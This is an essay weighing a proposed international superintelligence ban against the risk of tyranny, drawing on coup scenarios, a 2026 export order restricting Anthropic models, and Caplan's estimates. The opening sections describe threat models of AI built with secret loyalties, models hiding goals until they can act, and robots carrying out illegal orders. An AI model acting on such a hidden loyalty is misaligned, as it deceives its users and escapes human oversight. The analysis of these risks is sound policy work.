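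If robots replaced soldiers and software replaced civil servants, a leader would no longer need their consent. A leader could gain this power without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army buys robots in a hurry because a rival country is arming, and the head of state insists that they follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

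A company executive could also build AI that appears to serve its users but secretly works for one person, which would be harder to spot. If the company's AI researchers were themselves AI systems, the executive could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build it into the following one, and eventually the armed forces might buy the resulting models. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues described such deception as basic and easy to discover.

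The coup might also come from someone who has much better AI than everyone else and uses it to plan strategy, hack weapons or design new ones. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of about 100 million H100 chips. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, that would be enough to run between a million and ten billion AI workers, a wide range because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Even the low figure is nearly eight times the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and the coup's leader would not have to persuade any of the AI workers to take part.

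These dangers make one another worse. For example, an executive with the best AI could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. But the evidence consists of scenarios and reasoning about incentives, and Davidson and colleagues wrote that all of these dangers would require AI much more capable than the models of April 2025.

### Wealth and information

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes two further routes that don't require a coup. Hadshar also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so this extends the same argument and isn't independent support for it.

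One way AI could concentrate power is through the economy. Governments currently benefit from healthy, contented citizens, who work productively, pay taxes and seldom rebel. If governments got most of their revenue from AI companies, they would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. A company might even become richer than the rest of the world combined, although today no company earns as much as 1 per cent of global GDP. Hadshar admits that many complications make this less likely.

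The other route is control of information. In a fictional example, two AI companies propose a merger that would give them 60 per cent of the computing used for American AI. When citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger, the assistants, which the same two companies make, argue persuasively that it is good for the country. Daniel Kokotajlo expressed a similar fear in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He predicted that without a slowdown, one to three companies could take all the jobs while choosing their models' values in secret.

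The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which route to concentrated power was the most important. All the routes require years of further AI progress, so a ban would help prevent them. In each one, a government might be the victim of a coup, its organizer, or a customer of the company that carries it out.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments already have considerable power over AI companies, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

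Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model without a license. This order, which people often call the ban on Fable, was an export control. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

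Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models (Reuters, 2026). A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same code, including older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the government had cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable to stop something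 that foreign spies could do with other models.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which reported the decision, called the original order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised officials more early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint work.

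Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who prompt Fable receive its answers but not its weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has exported the model to them. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but applied it to nearly every foreigner.

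MIRI's picture of a few unsupervised executives needs some revision, because one cabinet secretary shut down a leading company's best products within hours, using a confidential letter and a law that Congress hadn't written for that purpose. If superintelligence arrived on the present path, officials would probably be among the few people in charge or be giving those people orders.

The order also fits Davidson and colleagues' prediction that access to AI will narrow as it becomes more dangerous. Anthropic could keep Mythos and continue developing its successor, but fewer people could use Mythos, and for several days the government decided which organizations had access. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). These restrictions may have been sensible, but each left a smaller group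 with access to the most powerful models.

### When a company refuses

In an earlier dispute, Anthropic acted like an official who refuses to carry out an order. The Pentagon wanted the company's Claude models to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which stops the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

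A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the company was still fighting another designation, under a different law, in a separate court. After the ruling, a Pentagon official said publicly that Anthropic remained a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

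Courts and a company that refuses to cooperate can evidently still obstruct a government. But a company's refusal works only if its competitors refuse too, since the Pentagon can otherwise buy AI from them. It also works only while the government needs the company's cooperation, and a president with AI that could replace the company's engineers would need it less.

Both episodes weaken the assumption that the state would leave AI alone without a ban. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures, but says the June order didn't meet that standard. Critics of a ban are right that a treaty would give officials new powers, but they should compare those powers with the ones officials are already improvising.

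### What if superintelligence is not near, or not decisive?

MIRI's reply is much weaker if superintelligence is several decades away. The controls in a ban would begin immediately and have to tighten as training methods improved, while the dictatorship they were supposed to prevent might not arise until the next generation. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. People who share that view have much more reason to accept a ban than people who don't.

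The reply also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else. That depends on how quickly the leader can pull ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a company with a four-month lead over its rivals would be about as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a model that could barely hold a conversation. But the same estimate leaves a 60 per cent chance of slower progress, which would give rivals a better chance of keeping up.

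Davidson and colleagues don't think a coup requires superintelligence, or even a single leading company. AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could be enough. If they are right, the present path is more dangerous, but a ban on superintelligence alone might not prevent a coup. The 2025 Statement would prohibit only AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially everything, so companies could still build the AI that worries Davidson and colleagues. The MIRI agreement would do better because it is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

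### Competition and open models

Without a ban, competition might spread power more widely. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one database of the most expensive models lists only four groups between 2000 and 2020 but more than twenty since then. Catching up is also cheaper than leading. They cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to match a given model falls threefold. If this year's best model cost $1 billion, next year's would cost $2.5 billion, but by then a rival could match this year's for about $330 million. Governments and criminals might also spread power by stealing models, though that would be less welcome.

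They still expect power to become more concentrated, because costs are rising beyond what most companies can afford, automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, and governments may merge companies into a single national project. It is hard to say whether they are right. The fact that eight models could reproduce Fable's code suggests that several companies are close together at ordinary tasks. But Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, so a market that is competitive in everyday uses could still have a clear leader in the abilities that would help with a coup.

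*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, accepts that power could become concentrated by default but denies that this is inevitable, because people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency, and some safety, to keep power dispersed. The essay compares AI with the huge computers of the 1960s, which hobbyists eventually replaced with cheap personal ones, and warns that "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means". This is a reasonable warning for supporters of a ban, but the essay also says that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, the opposite of what happened to computers in the 1970s, and doesn't explain what would reverse that.

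Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep using models that already exceed the training limit, but nobody could train new ones to match them. The companies with the best models when the ban began would keep their advantage for as long as the ban lasted, unless they published the weights or someone stole them. Most other countries would remain their customers. MIRI suggests offering governments access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, which would help them but leave them dependent on whoever provided it. A ban would prevent the most extreme concentration of power but preserve much of the concentration that already exists.

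MIRI compares its draft with the present path, but there are other choices. Davidson and colleagues believe other measures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels if work started immediately. They want companies to check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups, and they want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Plan A would slow development until companies in several countries had caught up. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer for everyone else if they automated them last.

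### Would a ban produce secret state projects?

A ban could stop companies from developing superintelligent AI and leave that work to governments that ignore the ban. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that states won't restrain a technology they associate with survival. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China developed its own, and within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making a phone chip that the controls should have prevented. This shows that China can work around restrictions a rival imposes, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do under restrictions it had agreed to and could check on both sides.

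In 2025, MIRI thought that large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but might be built as governments recognized what superintelligence could do for them. It names secret projects by member governments as one of the main ways the agreement could fail.

If such a project succeeded, power would probably be even more concentrated than after an open race, since the winner would have no competitors close behind and no outsiders able to test its models. Davidson and colleagues think a centralized government project could gain a lead of many years. They imagine the director of such a project replacing its human researchers with AI that answers only to him, hiding the same loyalty in the army's robots, and surrounding the White House. They advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

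A ban would make it less likely that anybody gets superintelligence, but worse if somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that without a ban there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence they can control, and that half the time this leaves a few people ruling everyone else. The risk of tyranny is then 25 per cent. If a secret project under a ban had a 10 per cent chance of success, and success always led to tyranny, the risk from superintelligence would be 10 per cent. The ban would therefore reduce the total risk of tyranny unless enforcing it added at least 15 percentage points. Different assumptions could reverse this result, for example that governments would cheat easily or that the enforcers would be especially dangerous.

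The same problem would return when the ban ended. MIRI imagines that a cautious, internationally monitored project would then build superintelligence, and someone would have to control that project. MIRI argues that a ban would give governments time to work out how, which is better than leaving the decision to a company's executives in the middle of a race. But a ban would still only postpone the problem, and governments might use the time badly.

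### Are states more dangerous than companies?

Séb Krier objects to Plan A on the grounds that most of history's horrors depended on states, not commercial monopolies. His objection applies even more strongly to a ban. Companies have rarely had armies, prisons or the power to conscript people, and customers and employees can usually leave. On this view, MIRI worries about the wrong people and would give new powers to the institutions with the worst record.

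Krier is right that companies have historically been less dangerous than states, but this was partly because they needed human workers and had fewer soldiers. An executive with a loyal robot army would have neither limitation. Past monopolies are therefore weak evidence about a company that controlled a superintelligence, because such a company would have the coercive power that Krier fears from the state.

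His point is also an argument against continuing without a ban, because the same governments would exist and some of them would have much better AI. Two of the three groups that Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to stage a coup are heads of state and military officials. If states are the main danger, the case for a ban depends on whether they would be more dangerous with chip inspectors or with superintelligence. Krier can avoid that choice because he doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. If he is right, a ban is much harder to justify.

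### Repression with the models that already exist

A ban could leave governments able to use AI for surveillance, although supporters sometimes suggest it would protect people from this. MIRI includes mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the risks of advanced AI that might justify a halt, but its draft would leave existing models in use, and governments can monitor citizens' messages without superintelligence. The Pentagon dispute was about existing Claude models, and Anthropic took the possibility of mass surveillance seriously enough to risk losing a large customer.

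A government could also improve its tools without breaking the ban. The draft would allow some further training of existing models, which might be enough to adapt one to police files or a minority language. Chip factories could keep operating under inspection, so surveillance would get cheaper even if the models never got smarter. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did, and there is no reason to expect policing to be an exception.

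Privacy would also be at risk without a ban. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and companies with more dangerous models will have reasons to keep more.

A ban would do more to prevent the replacement of soldiers and officials, because current AI can't yet do most of their work. A dictator can use surveillance to identify opponents, but still needs people to arrest them, and those people might refuse. How much of this protection a ban preserved would depend on when it began. If it began in 2028, governments would still have the models of 2028, which might be good enough to make arrests without human officers.

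## How should lasting tyranny be weighed against AI catastrophe?

Soldiers and officials can abandon a ruler who depends on them, and even a ruler whom everyone obeys eventually dies. Critics such as Belrose fear that a ban's enforcers might escape both limits. Writers disagree about how hard to reverse a repressive order must be to count as totalitarian lock-in. One definition in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's much stricter definition requires a single supreme authority, run by advanced AI, whose values never change. A ban's enforcers could conceivably rule for generations, but they would probably have to break the ban to build the kind of authority Riedel describes.

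### What ended past tyrannies

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He reserves the word "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature and use mass terror to do it. By the estimates he uses, these governments killed more than 100 million civilians, about 65 million of them in Mao's China. Ordinary authoritarian governments are less ambitious, and many have lasted a long time.

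Caplan starts from George Orwell's list in *1984* of four ways a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, popular revolt, a challenge from a discontented group just below it, or loss of the will to rule. Conquest ended Nazi Germany, where Hitler had no serious opponents at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and then their successors relented. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

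Popular revolt matters little in this account. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because succession had brought leaders to power who doubted Communist rule. They knew people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve the old system.

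A regime can shut out foreign influence, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and its rivals may eventually become strong enough to remove it. Caplan admits that he has few cases and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. North Korea also fits his theory badly. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, even though the country borders a rich democracy. The regime now has nuclear weapons to deter the conquest Caplan thought such states would eventually face.

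### Caplan's fear of a world government

Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to envy, and the government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because none would make the others look bad.

He expects that a world government would begin democratically, as countries gave up a little sovereignty at a time to deal with shared dangers. In his environmental example, separate treaties prove inadequate, so governments adopt a common policy, pressure countries that stay out, and create a global agency that ends up running much of what used to be domestic policy. The same story could easily be told about AI. He also warns that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave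 danger, and supporters of a ban would have trouble denying that they fit this description.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He repeated the 5 per cent figure on Econlib (2008), where he wrote that such an outcome is probably more likely than most people think.

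Caplan's estimates are hard to reconcile with his view that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. He puts the overall risk of lasting totalitarianism at 5 per cent, and the risk under a single world government at 25 per cent. Together, these figures imply at most a 20 per cent chance that the number of countries falls to one. Perhaps he has a looser kind of government in mind when he calls world government likely.

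The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent still shows how much of his fear depends on countries merging. The MIRI agreement would not abolish any country, so by this measure its risk belongs near the bottom of the range. But two governments would hold most of the power, and if both became totalitarian, officials in each would no longer have the other country as an example of how people could live better.

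### How AI could make a regime permanent

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and more cameras would have done little to expose the secret skeptics within the Party, who were the real threat. He worried more about technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans to detect disloyal officials, genetic selection for obedience, and treatments that keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

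In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, could solve this problem more completely. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because their members die, change their minds and pursue their own interests. An institution run by AI could store a detailed record of its goals, perhaps as a complete AI system that can answer questions about them, and keep copies in many places. Error-correcting software would stop the copies from degrading. The institution could check its working AIs against the original and replace any that had drifted. AIs could also replace soldiers and officials, who might otherwise defect.

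In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if the world's main economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely. Lasting that long would also require AI that reliably keeps the goals its builders give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Holden Karnofsky, who had made a similar claim about societies lasting billions of years, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that the discussion was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* filled in much of the reasoning, but no one can test a prediction about the next million years.

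### Would a ban keep this technology from tyrants?

If this argument is right, a ban would withhold the technology most able to make tyranny permanent. Officials who abused the ban's powers would still grow old and need subordinates willing to obey them. Their regime would be more like the Soviet Union than Riedel's unchanging authority. Someone who mainly fears permanent tyranny therefore has a reason to support a ban, even if it makes an ordinary dictatorship somewhat more likely.

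The enforcers of a ban would be in the best position to break it. They would know where the chips are and which people can do the research, and they might be able to switch off everyone else's computers. A government that became tyrannical during a ban could start building superintelligence, and its rule would only have to last until the project succeeded. The main protection is that the United States and China would inspect each other, which would work as long as they remained rivals and neither could hide a large project.

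A ban would also leave most of Caplan's list untouched. MIRI would encourage the use of AI in medicine, which could include research on aging. A ruling party could use existing models to search its members' messages for signs of disloyalty. A ban would make permanent tyranny much harder to build, but it wouldn't restore all the weaknesses of the regimes that collapsed in the twentieth century.

### The comparison as a formula

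Caplan concedes that a slight risk of totalitarianism would be worth accepting if humanity could not survive any other way. That is a comparison of expected harm, and it can be written as a formula. A ban is better if:

(fall in the chance of AI catastrophe) × (badness of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of lasting tyranny) × (badness of lasting tyranny)

Both changes have to cover the whole future, so a ban that postponed a catastrophe by ten years without making it less likely eventually to happen would add almost nothing to the left side. The formula also leaves out the benefits people would lose during a ban, such as new medicines, and those losses count against the ban.

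*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) warned of permanent tyranny. In the debate about that post, one commenter estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if efforts to enforce a global pause succeeded, and only a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure to align AI. At the midpoints of 35 and 1.5 per cent, a ban that eliminated the whole risk from AI would be worth having only if lasting tyranny were less than about one twenty-third as bad as the catastrophe.

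Other people start from very different numbers. The AI researcher David Krueger, who helped to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* The table shows the largest rise in the chance of lasting tyranny, in percentage points, that different readers should accept in exchange for a ban that works perfectly:

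| Chance of AI catastrophe without a ban | If tyranny is half as bad | If it is equally bad | If it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 |

If the commenter is right that the rise would be about 35 points, the reader at 10 per cent should oppose a ban in all three columns. The reader at 50 per cent should support it unless tyranny is more than about 1.4 times as bad as extinction.

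Caplan's estimates lead to a much smaller rise. Suppose a ban added 10 percentage points to the chance of a single world government and cut the chance of having at least as many countries as today by the same amount. The chance of lasting tyranny would rise by about 2.5 points (a tenth of the difference between 25 and 0.1 per cent). The reader at 10 per cent should then support the ban in every column. Caplan wasn't estimating the effects of an AI ban, so this is only an illustration based on his numbers.

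### Which number drives the disagreement?

The two extreme positions differ mostly in their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, raising the commenter's chance of catastrophe from 1.5 per cent to 50 would change their conclusion, but lowering their tyranny figure from 35 points to 2.5 would not, because 2.5 is still more than 1.5. Belrose made the same point in the discussion, saying that optimism about alignment reduces the expected benefit of a pause and so gives its unintended consequences more relative weight.

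For a reader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, the answer depends on how likely tyranny is, and that depends on how a ban would be enforced. Another participant objected that the estimate of a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny didn't specify the kind of enforcement, which could be a new world body with military powers that stops chip production or an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. The commenter who gave the estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought a pause would very likely need global governance, and that most of the risk of tyranny came from such governance. Someone who thinks inspections of chips and data centers would be enough therefore has little reason to adopt the estimate.

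Readers also have to subtract the risk of tyranny without a ban, for example through a coup carried out with AI. If that risk were 25 per cent, a ban with a 35 per cent risk would raise the risk of tyranny by only 10 percentage points, and the reader at 10 per cent would break even if the two outcomes were equally bad. If the risk without a ban were above 35 per cent, the ban would reduce both dangers.

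People who are optimistic about alignment should be especially careful with this step, because AI that reliably obeyed its owners would also be more useful to a dictator.

### Is lasting tyranny as bad as extinction?

Most people survive even terrible regimes. Three quarters of Cambodia's population was still alive after three years of the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian government. But Caplan suggests that "an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours likewise suggests that permanent totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, and uses Toby Ord's category of an enforced dystopia from which humanity can't recover.

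How long a tyranny would last matters a great deal. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year would last 100 years on average and have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance of collapse to 1 in 100,000, the regime would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving that long. Tyranny with advanced AI could therefore destroy far more of the future than tyranny without it, even if daily life under both were equally miserable.

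For people who care about the very long run, how long a tyranny lasts can matter more than the other numbers. If humanity could otherwise expect a million good years, a tyranny that made 1,000 of them worthless would be a thousandth as bad as extinction. Even the commenter's estimates would then favor a ban, because 1.5 is far more than a thousandth of 35. The commenter's conclusion depends on the tyranny being permanent, or nearly so, and a ban would make a tyranny harder to sustain forever as long as the enforcers also obeyed it.

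This calculation faces two serious objections. First, people might suffer so much under a regime that their lives would be worse than not existing, so a long tyranny could be worse than extinction. Second, a tyranny of 60 years would effectively be permanent for someone alive now. Parents deciding what world to leave their children would find little comfort in knowing that the regime will probably collapse in the next century.

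Tyranny might also fail to prevent the catastrophe. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news, and gives the example of Stalin ignoring overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But these governments can be very effective once they decide on a goal, as Stalin's was when he made the atomic bomb his priority. A totalitarian government might enforce a ban ruthlessly, or it might build superintelligence while its frightened engineers kept quiet about the warning signs, in which case the world would suffer both tyranny and the catastrophe.

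### A ban that might not last

Opponents of a ban often assume that it would last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) compares it with the bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes, which governments may never lift. Plan A instead argues that even a well-implemented halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. A passage from the plan, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, argues that "treaties can't last forever" and points out that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after thirty years.

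Arms control seems a better comparison than the ban on cloning. That ban is easy to keep because no government expects cloning to make it more powerful than its rivals. Governments would be much more tempted to build superintelligence, and the temptation would grow as building it became cheaper.

According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, and individual estimates of the chance that the deal happens at all range from 3 to 15 per cent. These figures imply a chance of about 2 to 8 per cent that governments will adopt the deal and keep it in good order for a decade. If the danger of collapse stayed constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year. The deal would then have a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30, which are poor odds for anyone who thinks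 safety research will take decades.

Friedman argues that better monitoring won't solve this, because inspectors can find out whether a government is keeping an agreement but can't give the government a reason to stay in it as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

A control system that may fall apart within ten years is unlikely to sustain permanent tyranny, but it also gives less protection from AI. If a collapsed ban left both risks where they would have been without it, its benefit and harm would shrink by the same proportion. If we count the 48 per cent as complete failure, the benefit for the reader who puts catastrophe at 50 per cent would fall from 50 points to 26, and the commenter's estimated rise in the risk of tyranny would fall from 35 points to 18. The ban would still be worth having if the two outcomes were equally bad.

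In a real collapse, the risk of tyranny probably wouldn't fall as much as the protection, because governments could leave the treaty and keep the registers of researchers and the taps on data centers they had set up to enforce it. If the risk of tyranny stayed at 35 points while protection fell to 26, the same reader should oppose the ban. Legislatures could reduce this danger by making the domestic powers lapse automatically if the treaty ends, at least in countries where the government obeys the courts.

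The race might also resume in worse conditions than before, because countries would have far more computing power after years of building data centers under Plan A. Friedman thinks the plan's remedy, destroying the new chips if the deal ends, could backfire. A government that expected to lose its computers in a crisis might seize or sabotage the other side's first.

A ban that stopped the construction of data centers would leave less to fight over. One person who had worked on Plan A wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that they preferred a version built around heavy restrictions on the supply of computing, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. According to Plan A, the best versions of a full halt would be openly temporary from the start, and the time would be used to prepare.

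### Acting without reliable numbers

None of these probabilities is based on a record of past cases. Averaging them doesn't help much, because nearly all of each average comes from the higher guess. Averaging the pessimist's 50 per cent chance of catastrophe with the 1.5 per cent estimate gives about 26 per cent. Averaging the commenter's 35 points for tyranny with the 2.5-point estimate gives about 19 points. The ban comes out slightly ahead if the two outcomes are equally bad, but only because of which guesses were averaged.

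There is also no safe default. Caplan concludes from the twentieth century that people underrate moderation and inaction, since few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time and some of the attempted solutions killed millions. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the future. He argues that free societies could tolerate more crime than the Soviet bloc because an individual criminal could do only limited damage, and that freedom becomes an existential risk when technology removes that limit. His argument, like Bostrom's case for surveillance, is mainly about individuals, so it applies less well to AI that only a few large companies can build.

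One commenter on Belrose's post asked why governments shouldn't wait for evidence before coordinating an international pause. Another replied that when a direct test could itself cause the disaster, people must rely on less direct evidence. That is reasonable, but it could justify almost any restriction unless the restriction's supporters also say what evidence would make them relax it. A third commenter worried that if nobody can appeal to evidence, people who disagree about the risk have no way to persuade each other and can only fight.

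Since both disasters could be irreversible, it makes sense to begin with measures that reduce one risk without adding much to the other. Friedman, who thinks Plan A is unrealistic, would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can take back. Registering large clusters of chips fits this approach because it gives officials little power over ordinary people. It is also harder to do later, since every unrecorded chip adds to the eventual search. Lists of researchers are quicker to compile and more dangerous if misused, so governments have less reason to start with them.
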